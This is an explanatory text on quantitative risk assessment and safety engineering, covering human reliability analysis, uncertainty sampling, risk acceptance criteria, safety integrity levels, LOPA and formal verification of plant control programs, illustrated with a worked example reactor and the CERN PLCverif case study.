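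Boring and Blackman explain how to estimate the probability of human error with SPAR-H, a method that American regulators and nuclear companies widely use. The analyst starts with a fixed error probability, 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button, and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and the time available.

For the example plant, suppose that stress doubles both values and that a confusing display multiplies the diagnosis error by ten:

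- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The operator therefore fails about 20% of the time, almost always because of a wrong diagnosis, so a clearer display would reduce failures far more than a better button would.

Multiplication can also give impossible answers. If the operator were poorly trained and this multiplied the diagnosis error by ten again, the result would be 2. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a correction that keeps the probability below one. Here b is the base value and M is the product of the multipliers:

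p = bM ÷ (b(M − 1) + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99 ≈ 0.67

The last step is to allow for dependence between people or between successive actions. Suppose a supervisor could also notice that pump B is still running, and would miss it 20% of the time if working alone. But the supervisor sees the same confusing display and may trust the operator's judgement. An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), provides five levels of dependence, from which the analyst chooses one to calculate the chance that the second person errs if the first already has.

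| Dependence | Chance that the second person also errs | With p = 0.2 | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The choice of level changes the answer by up to a factor of five, and it rests largely on the analyst's judgement.

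### How well do these predictions match real crews?

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) compared predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) with the performance of licensed reactor operators. Fourteen crews faced simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each of 15 actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

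Each type of accident had a basic version and a harder one. In one type, a tube broke in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water. All 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in time in the basic version. In the harder version, some of the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the generator in time.

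In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. Before the generators boiled dry, the crews had to start cooling the reactor by injecting water and releasing coolant through relief valves. In the harder version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and seven of the ten crews with usable data started too late. Some crews watched the levels but were too absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply to work out what was happening.

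Even without the highest and lowest values, predictions for the same action typically varied by a factor of about 10 for the loss of water and about 100 for the broken tube. Many teams underestimated the chance of failure at the hardest actions. Some had correctly identified what would make an action difficult but had not raised its error probability to match. Teams that described specific ways a crew might fail often predicted what crews did, although their probability estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

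NRC also found that no method was consistently pessimistic. These results do not support the assumption that a simple method gives safely high values, which regulators often make when they use one to screen out unimportant actions.

The analyst teams also handled dependence poorly. Most had used dependence rules based on THERP and predicted a higher chance of a second failure, but all seven crews that started the alternative cooling too late still started it before the core would have been damaged. NRC suggests that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover from its first mistake, whereas analysts tend to focus on fixed facts such as whether the same crew performs both actions.

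The small number of crews limits the conclusions we can draw about the easier actions. With the Jeffreys prior, no failures in ten attempts gives a 90% range for the failure probability of 0.0002 to 0.17, which is compatible with very different predictions. The evidence is stronger for the hardest actions because many crews failed at them.

The international study had only one case of two teams using the same method, so its organisers could not easily separate a method's faults from the analysts' choices. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this at an American plant's training simulator. Analysts could also visit the plant and interview its staff, because some teams in the first study had felt handicapped without that access.

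*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on nine teams that predicted how four crews would perform. Two teams used each of four methods, and the ninth used a hybrid. All four crews failed at the hardest action, three failed at the next hardest, and none failed at the other two actions with data. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, but many underestimated the hardest one. Two teams using the same method usually gave probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

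Much of the remaining disagreement came from choices that the methods leave to analysts, such as how to divide a task or how much credit to give for correcting a mistake. Time estimates also mattered. Liao and colleagues warn that small differences in timing can change the result a lot when a method bases the error probability on the time available.

The second study gave somewhat more consistent predictions, but its analysts had advantages. Some had taken part in the first study, and they may have understood American crews better than foreign ones. Together, the studies support using HRA to find and rank difficult actions, but not treating a human error probability as accurate to better than a factor of about ten.

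### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Analysts distinguish random variation from lack of knowledge. Random variation would remain even if they knew every failure rate exactly. If pump A stops 0.2 times a year on average, it has an 82% chance of running through any given year without stopping, but nobody can predict the years in which it will stop. Lack of knowledge is uncertainty about the rate itself, which might be 0.1 or 0.4 instead. More data reduce only the lack of knowledge. A frequency of 0.0021 explosions a year describes random variation, and a range around that figure shows how uncertain analysts are about the frequency itself.

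To calculate the range, analysts usually use Monte Carlo sampling. They give each uncertain input a distribution, and a computer draws one value from each, calculates the explosion frequency and repeats the process thousands of times. Suppose the loss-of-flow frequency has a median of 0.3 a year and the trip's failure probability has a median of 0.0071. Three draws might look like this:

| Draw | Losses of flow per year | Chance that the trip fails | Explosions per year |
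|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.030 | 0.0105 |

After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results and takes the middle 9,000 as a 90% range. A course from the Idaho National Laboratory also teaches Latin hypercube sampling, in which the computer divides each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each. This covers rare high and low values with fewer draws.

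Suppose both inputs in the example follow lognormal distributions, a common choice for estimates that may be wrong by a large factor. Suppose also that the 95th percentile is three times the median for the loss of flow and five times the median for the trip. The explosion frequency then has a median of 0.0021 a year and a 90% range from about 0.0003 to 0.015, or from once in 3,300 years to once in 67 years. Its mean is about 0.0043, twice the median, because a few very high values raise the average. An analyst who reports an explosion frequency should therefore specify whether it is the median or the mean.

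If the failure probabilities of two identical sensors are estimated from the same data, each run should use the same value for both, because if one estimate is too low, so is the other. Suppose the sensors fail independently, each with a probability Q that is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. Drawing Q separately for each sensor gives an average probability of 0.0001 that both fail. Using the same value for both gives 0.000164, which is 64% higher.

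Giving a probability as a range makes it harder to mistake an estimate for a fact. In 1969 a NASA group proposed numerical safety goals for the Space Shuttle, including a maximum 1% chance of death or injury per mission. NASA did not adopt them. According to Bedford and Cooke, the stated reason was that managers treat such numbers as absolute judgements, whatever warnings come with them.

People can misread a range in the same way. Sampling covers only the inputs and scenarios in the model. The wrong material in tank A might add 0.002 explosions a year, nearly doubling the calculated 0.0021, but if the analyst has left that scenario out, none of the 10,000 draws will include it. More draws would not add it, correct a wrong assumption about how long the excess of A lasts, or reveal a shared cause that nobody considered. A range based on one HRA method also leaves out the differences between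 methods, which is one reason why whole risk studies of the same plant can disagree.

Analysts can test some of these assumptions by changing the model and repeating the calculation. To look for missing scenarios, they have to go back to the HazOp, the accident records and the people who run the plant.

### Can a program have a probability of failure?

In the example, the trip's logic fails with probability 0.001 per demand. If the logic consists of relays, the analyst can estimate that number from records of similar relays. If it is a computer program, engineers disagree about whether such a probability is meaningful.

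Those who reject assigning a probability to software failure point out that programs do not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program does the same thing every time. A software failure is therefore a design error, often in the requirements, that has been present from the start. Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in system safety, has long defended this position. If nobody had written R4, which keeps pump B off until an operator confirms that the reactor contains enough A, a program that restarted pump B too soon would still meet its specification. On this view, engineers should look for such errors and remove them, because a small probability in a fault tree may only hide them.

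Defenders of software failure probabilities agree that the program is deterministic, but point out that its inputs vary. Suppose the program mishandles one pattern, in which the flow of A drops, recovers for a second and drops again. If one loss of flow in 1,000 follows that pattern, the program will fail on one demand in 1,000, and nobody can predict which. This probability applies to the program in a particular plant, and would change if the flow behaved differently.

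Expert groups have mostly sided with those who defend assigning probabilities to software failure. In 1997 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that analysts could obtain bounded estimates of software failure probability from random testing and expert judgement, though one member, Leveson, did not agree. In 2009 a panel that Brookhaven National Laboratory convened for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that analysts could treat software failure probabilistically, because nobody knows all the conditions that trigger it.

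The defenders have the better argument about meaning, but a reliable number is much harder to get. With the Jeffreys prior, an estimate of 0.001 requires about 500 demands without a failure, and those demands must resemble the ones the plant will produce. Much smaller probabilities soon require more testing than anyone can do. A change to the program may also make the earlier tests irrelevant. In the small example, if the logic's true failure probability were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the explosion frequency would return to 0.0048 a year, cancelling the whole benefit of the second sensor.

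Nuclear regulators have not agreed on one method for estimating software failure probabilities. Analysts commonly treat a software error as a common-cause failure that disables every channel running the same program. They choose a small probability, based partly on how carefully the developers worked, and then vary it to see whether their conclusions change. A group of mainly European nuclear regulators advises extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

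American regulators do not rely on the number alone either. They expect designers of digital protection systems to consider what would happen if one software error disabled every channel, and have often required a backup that works differently. Since 2023, their policy has also let designers use risk estimates to justify other measures. In the example plant, a suitable backup might be a simple flow switch on the line for A that cuts power to pump B through its own contactor, without software.

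## How do engineers decide whether a calculated risk is low enough?

With a second sensor on its trip, the example plant would explode about 0.0021 times a year, or once in about 480 years. To decide whether that is acceptable, engineers compare the figure with a risk criterion. A regulator or the plant's owner has to choose the criterion, because no calculation can establish what level of risk is acceptable.

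### Limits on the risk to one person

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, usually the one most exposed, will die from a hazard in a given year. British regulators divide it into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and one in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk in the middle band for some benefit, provided it is kept under control and reduced where possible.

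The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most dangerous workplaces in Great Britain, published its figures in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the nuclear figures in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

| Risk per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| HSE: death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
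| HSE: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| ONR: death of a person on or off the site from a radiation accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| ONR: accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The operator who spends 10% of the time near the example reactor has a risk of about 1 in 4,800 a year from the explosion. That is within HSE's limit for workers, but would be about twice ONR's limit at a nuclear site. The operator also faces other dangers at work, so the risk from this explosion alone should be well below whichever limit applies.

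The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) explains that companies have to define their own tolerable risk. If the plant's owners decide that the reactor may explode at most once in 10,000 years, the operator's risk from the explosion would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

A plant can meet the limit on individual risk at every nearby house and still pose a risk of disaster at a crowded stadium slightly further away. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, often with an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N.

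The curve must stay below a line that serves as the criterion. In 2009, Duijm found that European practice was converging on a line that starts at a frequency of once in 1,000 years for one death and falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Under this criterion, an accident that kills 100 people may happen at most once in 10 million years, which matches ONR's lower figure.

HSE's criterion is much looser than the European line. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, while the European line would allow 50 deaths only once in 2.5 million years. The limits differ partly because HSE's figure marks the edge of the unacceptable band, and owners must still reduce smaller risks.

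Regulators also disagree about how steep the line should be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. A steeper line, which requires it to be 100 times rarer, gives large accidents extra weight, on the view that losing 100 people at once is worse than losing them one at a time. HSE noted that researchers had questioned this weighting.

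### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), whichever band it falls in and even if it already meets a limit. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

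Inspectors usually decide whether a risk is low enough by checking whether the employer follows recognised good practice. In harder cases they may compare the costs and benefits of a safety measure in money. No court has fixed how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation starts from a factor of 10 for high risks. The Health and Safety Executive's withdrawn guidance also gave an upper value of 10, and valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

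These old figures illustrate the test. Suppose a better trip would reduce the example plant's explosions from 0.0021 to 0.0001 a year for 25 years. It would prevent 0.002 × 0.1 × 25 = 0.005 deaths, worth £8,250. With a factor of 10, the owners could refuse to fit it only if it cost more than £82,500. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts the owner's savings from the cost. The trip would also prevent an average of 0.05 explosions, which would save the owners £100,000 if a new reactor costs £2 million. A trip priced at £150,000 would therefore have a net cost of £50,000, which is below the £82,500 limit, so they would have to fit it.

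This test may change for nuclear sites and perhaps elsewhere. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed legislation to replace "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a judgment that called the existing test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations, but Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that only 10 of the 47 had made significant headway by late September 2026. ONR is also revising the principles that contain its numerical targets and expects to publish them in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). HSE said in its 2025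 guidelines for inspectors that it did not intend to change the principles of its own framework.

### Targets for reactors and aircraft

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on risks that people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a reactor site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the accident and cancer rates of the time, these goals came to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

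Checking directly whether a plant meets the commission's goals takes a Level 3 PRA, so the commission's staff usually use simpler benchmarks. Core damage should happen at most about once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a large early release of radioactive material at most about once in 100,000 years. Lochbaum's example reactor, with core damage about once in 26,000 years, meets the first benchmark. The goals guide the commission's decisions but are not legal limits for each plant.

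Aviation regulators set a target for each type of failure. American and European rules require a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means about once in a billion flight hours or less often. No single failure may cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is.

The guidance derives the figure from past accidents. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the allowance. The 100 was an arbitrary round number. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions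 could meet the target for each one and still exceed the total allowance.

### From a target to an integrity level

The owners of the example plant can turn their explosion target into a requirement for the trip. The flow of A stops about 0.3 times a year, so the trip's probability of failure on demand may be at most:

0.0001 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.00033

This allocates the whole target explosion rate to loss of flow. If the wrong material in tank A caused 0.002 explosions a year, that alone would be 20 times the target, however good the trip was.

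IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below apply to safeguards that the plant needs no more than once a year. For safeguards used more often or continuously, the standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
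| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The trip needs SIL 3. The two-sensor design, at about 0.0071, is only in the SIL 2 band and is about 21 times over the limit. The contactor is still the part to improve first, but even with a perfect contactor the figure would be 0.0021, six times the limit.

Suppose the owners also duplicate the contactor and the logic, which is built from relays, and test everything monthly instead of yearly. If tests reveal every fault, this divides each part's average failure probability by 12. With a tenth of failures having a shared cause, the results are:

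- Two sensors: 0.000084
- Two sets of logic: 0.000008
- Two contactors: 0.000042
- Whole trip: about 0.00013

This meets the requirement. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, also generally requires a SIL 3 safeguard to keep working after one hardware fault, so the owners would need duplicate parts even if a single set were reliable enough.

### Layer of protection analysis

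Companies rarely build a fault tree for every serious entry on a HazOp worksheet. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simpler calculation that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 guide. The analyst works through one scenario at a time:

1. Take one cause and its consequence from the worksheet.
2. Estimate how often the cause happens, often to the nearest factor of ten.
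3. List the independent safeguards and give each a standard probability of failure, such as 0.1 for an operator who responds to an alarm.
4. Multiply these numbers and compare the result with the target.
5. If the result is too high, calculate how reliable an additional safeguard must be, and look up its SIL.

For loss of A's flow, an alarm with a failure probability of 0.1 would reduce the frequency of unprotected events from 0.3 to 0.03 a year. The trip would then be allowed to fail on one demand in 300 (0.0033), so SIL 2 would be enough. This would save the owners a lot of money, so the analyst should check whether 0.1 is realistic for the alarm. The earlier estimate for an operator with a confusing display was a 20% chance of failure, and even a good operator may not have time to act.

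The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the trip's own sensors, which fail together with probability 0.0011. When they do, the alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing. The trip's other parts contribute 0.0022, and for those failures the alarm still helps:

0.0011 + (0.0022 × 0.1) = 0.00132

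The analyst who assumed independence would have calculated 0.00033. The plant would explode about once in 2,500 years instead of once in 10,000.

Separate equipment reduces this problem but may not remove it. The crystals of A that block the other sensors could also block a flow switch with its own contactor. If crystals disabled every flow device on one demand in 2,000, they alone would cause 0.00015 explosions a year, which is more than the whole target.

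### Why software levels prescribe methods

If the trip's logic is a program, testing the installed trip more often will not make it more reliable, because the program's failures come from design errors. Tests also cannot confirm the strictest targets. Engineers might be able to simulate the 1,500 or so failure-free demands needed to support an estimate of 0.00033 failures per demand, but confirming the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take 500 million failure-free hours, or about 57,000 years.

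Under the standards, a program's integrity level therefore determines how carefully engineers must develop it. At higher levels, IEC 61508 recommends more rigorous specification, design, testing and review. It recommends formal methods, which include mathematical specification and proof, at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Developers must justify omitting a highly recommended method. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, similarly sets more objectives for programs whose failure would be more serious.

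*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps people out of areas with dangerous radiation at a German particle accelerator. The program has too many configurations to test them all. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked it using formal verification and found discrepancies between the program and its requirements, which the developers then corrected.

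Good development methods should prevent or find more errors, but following them does not demonstrate a failure rate. A program developed to SIL 3 might contain no dangerous errors, or one that causes a failure on one demand in ten. An analyst who enters a failure probability of 0.001 in a fault tree because the software is "SIL 3" is therefore making a judgement.

### Working towards the number

Critics of numerical targets say the targets encourage analysts to adjust a calculation until it passes. This would be easy with the improved trip, whose failure probability is about 0.00013 if a tenth of failures have a shared cause but about 0.0004 if three tenths do. Only the lower probability meets the target. Engineers could not tell from the plant's own records which fraction is right, so an analyst could assume the smaller one without falsifying anything, and would have a reason to if their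 employer had already bought the equipment.

Deliberately pessimistic assumptions are only a partial remedy. ONR warns that in studies of severe accidents they can make a useful improvement look pointless, because the calculated harm is severe with or without it. Realistic estimates can hide a point where a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse, so ONR also wants analysts to vary their assumptions.

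Regulators who defend using numbers reply that a calculated risk should be only one input to a decision. Bartel describes the American version, risk-informed regulation, as combining calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. When a reactor's owner proposes a change to the plant's licence, the commission's guidance is that any increase in risk should be small and that the change should meet the regulations, preserve several layers of defence, keep adequate safety margins and allow for later monitoring. ONR similarly expects a safety case to rest on several independent arguments, and wants PRA to reveal weaknesses in a design as well as produce a figure for comparison.

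This answers the objection only if the regulator is willing to reject a design that meets its target. It also makes decisions harder to predict, because engineers can disagree about what margin is adequate. For the example plant, the extra judgement seems worthwhile. ONR, like the Department of Defense, prefers avoiding a hazard to adding automatic protection, so an inspector could still ask about a mechanical link between the pumps even if the trip had reached SIL 3.

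## How does a hazard become a property that formal verification can prove?

If a program implements the example plant's trip logic, engineers can try to prove that it will always send pump B a stop command when too little A arrives. The hazard is recorded in the log as "B reaches or exceeds A in the reactor", but the program cannot measure the reactor's contents. It only receives flow readings and sends a command to a pump. Engineers therefore restate the hazard in steps until it refers only to those signals.

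### From the reactor to the program

| Step | In the example plant |
|---|---|
| Hazard | B reaches or exceeds A in the reactor |
| Safety constraint | The reactor always contains more A than B |
| Requirement on the controller | Whenever the measured flow of A is at or below a set limit, the controller orders pump B off within T seconds |
| Environment assumptions | The meters are accurate to a known margin; pump B obeys the order; the reactor starts with enough A |
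| Formal property | The requirement, written in temporal logic |
| Proof | Every possible behaviour of the program satisfies the property |

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar chain for conventional safety systems and divides the checking into two tasks. In validation, engineers argue that the requirements keep the system safe, given the assumptions about its environment. In verification, they show that the specification meets the requirements and that the program meets the specification. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation depends on identifying the right assumptions, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job.

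### Where the limit and the time come from

Both numbers in the requirement trace back to actions on the HazOp worksheet. For "no transfer of A", the team asked for a low-flow trip, and requirement R1 later set the trip's limit at the measured flow of B.

Stating the limit exactly exposes a gap in R1. Suppose each meter can be wrong by 2 litres a minute. If A flows at 98 litres a minute and B at 100, the meters might show 100 for A and 98 for B. R1 would then let pump B keep running, although more B than A is entering the reactor. The engineers can close the gap by setting the limit at the measured flow of B plus 4 litres a minute.

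T comes from the entry in which the line for A breaks, where the team asked for a trip fast enough to prevent an explosion. Suppose that just after start-up, when the reactor holds least A, the excess would last only 20 seconds without new A. The meter takes up to 5 seconds to register the loss, and pump B takes up to 10 seconds to stop after the order. The program has to fit into what is left:

5 + T + 10 < 20, so T < 5

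The engineers might choose T = 2 to leave some margin. They would have to recalculate T if pump B became more powerful, even though the proof about the program would still be correct.

### Writing the property in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "if". Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs against Structured Natural Language Requirements*, call it the most common way to formalise a requirement for model checking. With T = 2, the trip's property is:

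G (low → F[0,2] off)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| low | The measured flow of A is at or below the set limit |
| off | The controller is ordering pump B to stop |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| F[0,2] | At some moment from now until 2 seconds from now |
| G | At every moment |

The formula means that whenever the flow of A is low, the controller orders pump B off within 2 seconds. The time limit is essential because with a plain F, which means "eventually", a controller that waited a week would satisfy the formula.

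An industrial controller repeats a short cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. If each cycle takes one second, the engineers can replace the timed operator with X, which means "in the next cycle", and ∨, which means "or":

G (low → (off ∨ X off ∨ X X off))

This formula does not prevent the controller from ordering pump B off for one second and then on again. R4, which keeps pump B off until an operator confirms that the reactor contains enough A, needs its own formula:

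G (off → (off W start))

Here "start" means that the operator has given that confirmation and pressed the start button. W, "weak until", means that the left side stays true unless the right side becomes true. The more common U, "until", would also require the operator to press the button at some point, which no controller can guarantee.

Engineers can avoid writing such formulas by hand by using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates sentences in restricted English, such as "when low the controller shall within 2 seconds satisfy off", into temporal logic. But according to Ádám and colleagues, a FRET condition takes effect only when it becomes true. If pump B tripped and somebody restarted it while the flow of A was still low, the FRET sentence would not require a second trip, whereas the formula with G would, because it applies at every moment while the flow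 is low.

### Model checking and a faulty override

In model checking, a computer explores every state that a program can reach. Suppose the trip's programmer has noticed that the flow of A is always low when the plant starts, so the trip stops pump B immediately. The programmer therefore adds an override that disables the trip for 30 seconds after each start. The program runs once a second:

```
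if start:                   override := 30;  pump_B := on
if low and override = 0:    pump_B := off
if override > 0:            override := override - 1
```

The check then runs as follows:

1. The tool turns the program into a model. Its memory holds the order to pump B (on or off) and the override timer (0 to 30), which gives at most 62 states.
2. It lets the inputs "low" and "start" take any value in any cycle, because it has no model of the plant or the operator.
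3. It adds a monitor, a counter that starts when the flow is low and resets when the controller orders pump B off. If the counter reaches three cycles, the program has broken the property.
4. From the initial state, it works out every state the program could reach in one cycle, then every state reachable from those, and so on.
5. If it runs out of new states without a violation, it has proved the property for input sequences of any length. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there.

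For this program, the tool finds a violation within three cycles:

| Second | Start | Flow of A | Override left | Order to pump B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressed | Low | 30 | On |
| 1 | Not pressed | Low | 29 | On |
| 2 | Not pressed | Low | 28 | On |

An engineer can read this counterexample as a sequence of events in the plant. The operator starts pump B while the line for A is blocked, and the trip does nothing. Pump B would receive the signal to stop after 30 seconds and could take another 10 seconds to stop. By then it would have run for twice as long as the excess of A lasts.

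The programmer might shorten the override to 2 seconds, to match T. The tool would then find another counterexample, in which the operator holds the start button down and the override restarts in every cycle. A safer solution is to remove the override and have operators start pump A first:

```
if start:   pump_B := on
if low:     pump_B := off
```

This version satisfies both formulas. The later line takes priority, so swapping the two lines would let an operator keep pump B running without any A by holding the button down.

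Real programs have far more states. Khlaif and Khairullah (2022), in *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems*, give the example of a circuit that compares two 16-bit numbers, as a trip does when it compares two flows. Testing all 4.3 billion pairs at one per microsecond would take 1.2 hours. For 32-bit numbers it would take more than half a million years. Modern model checkers avoid this by representing a huge set of states with one logical formula and by removing parts of the program that cannot affect the property. Some programs are still too large to check, a problem called state-space explosion.

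### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, an engineer constructs a mathematical argument about the program and a computer checks each step. This can cover cases that a model checker would have to examine one at a time. Suppose brief dips in the meter reading cause false trips, so the programmer makes the trip wait for k low readings in a row:

```
if low:     n := n + 1     else n := 0
if start:   pump_B := on
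if n ≥ k:   pump_B := off
```

The claim is that whenever the last k readings were all low, the program orders pump B off. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the program starts and stays true after every cycle:

1. Invariant: n is the number of low readings in a row up to now.
2. Before the first cycle there are no readings and n is 0, so the invariant holds.
3. Suppose it holds before some cycle. If the new reading is low, both numbers rise by one. Otherwise, both become 0. The invariant therefore still holds afterwards.
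4. If the last k readings were low, then n is at least k, and the last line orders pump B off.

This proves the claim for every value of k. Most of the effort goes into finding the invariant, which is easy here but can be very hard for a large program.

The claim is also weaker than the original property. If k is 2 and the flow of A drops out every other second, the trip never acts, even though the reactor may be receiving too little A to keep it in excess. The proof is valid, but the program no longer meets R3, which requires the trip to act before B can catch up with A.

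### What CERN found in a radiation safety program

The program that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues verified for the German accelerator laboratory GSI is much larger than these examples. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another checked it with CERN's own tool, PLCverif. The requirements took the form of state machines, logic diagrams, assertions in the code, and tables showing which inputs should switch which outputs on or off.

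The main difficulty was that the program used built-in Siemens functions whose code is secret. One of these raises an error if a device's feedback signal does not respond in time. The CERN team ran this function in Siemens' simulator, recorded its behaviour in six tables of 25 cycles each, and wrote a replacement of about 100 lines. They then used PLCverif to confirm that the replacement matched the tables. The proofs about the whole program therefore assume that the Siemens function also behaves like the replacement in situations the team did not simulate.

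Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues report in *Working Together for Safer Systems* that the check produced 26 findings in the part of the program that stops the beam in a given area. Eight were bugs in the program. In nine, the program did what the safety engineers wanted but the specification was wrong. The other nine were documentation errors, such as misspelled variable names.

Incomplete requirements are the most common finding across CERN's projects. In a simplified example, one requirement is that an output turns on when one signal arrives, another is that it turns off when a different signal arrives, and neither covers both signals arriving together. The two-line trip program has the same ambiguity, because its result depends on which line comes last.

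Some counterexamples were false alarms. When the team checked one module alone, PLCverif could report a violation that depended on an input that the preceding module never produced. The remedy is to state the assumption about the input and prove separately that the preceding module guarantees it.

Neither paper gives the hours spent, so another company cannot use the project to estimate how much work verification would take. The effort went into agreeing on precise requirements and building models of the secret functions.

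### Wheel brakes and injected faults

In aviation, engineers have started directly from the safety requirements from a hazard assessment. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues worked with Boeing on a published example of a passenger aircraft's brakes and took five of its safety requirements. One requires the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off to be "extremely remote", and another requires unintended braking of every wheel late in the take-off run to be "extremely improbable".

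An ordinary proof cannot establish that something is improbable, so the team divided the work and first proved that the brakes behave correctly when nothing is broken. For each component, they wrote a temporal-logic contract that pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. They used a tool to check that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system. To keep the models small, they represented hydraulic pressure as a whole number from 0 to 10 and each wheel as either rolling or stopped.

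Bozzano and colleagues then added faults to the model and used a tool to find the combinations that would violate each requirement. The published example reported that its third design could not keep the brakes' operating modes separate, which led to a fourth. They showed that this flaw affected more designs than the example reported, and built a variant of the second design to show that engineers could have found the problem earlier.

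The tool that injected the faults was xSAP, which Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe in detail. For the example plant, engineers would first have to extend the model beyond the program. The property "low → off" holds even if the meter for A sticks at a normal reading, because "low" refers to the reading and not to the real flow. With the pipes, pumps and reactor in the model, they can use the original safety constraint as the property: the reactor always contains more A than B. The analysis then takes these steps:

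1. The engineers choose faults from a library, such as a reading that sticks or drifts downwards, and specify whether each is permanent or comes and goes.
2. The tool adds these faults to the model as events that may or may not happen.
3. A model checker searches for a combination of faults that breaks the property.
4. The tool removes any fault that the combination does not need, which leaves a minimal cut set.
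5. It excludes that set and searches again, until no other combination breaks the property.
6. It joins the cut sets with an OR gate to make a fault tree.

For loss of A's flow, the tool should find the same nine pairs as the hand-drawn fault tree, each with one cause of lost flow and one failed part of the trip. If the program still contained the 30-second override, the tool would also find that a blocked line alone is enough to cause an explosion during start-up. An analyst working from a drawing of the trip could easily miss this, because the drawing would not show the override. If the plant starts ten times a year and A fails to flow on one start in 200, the override would cause 0.05 explosions a year, about ten times the 0.0048 that the analyst calculated for the original trip.

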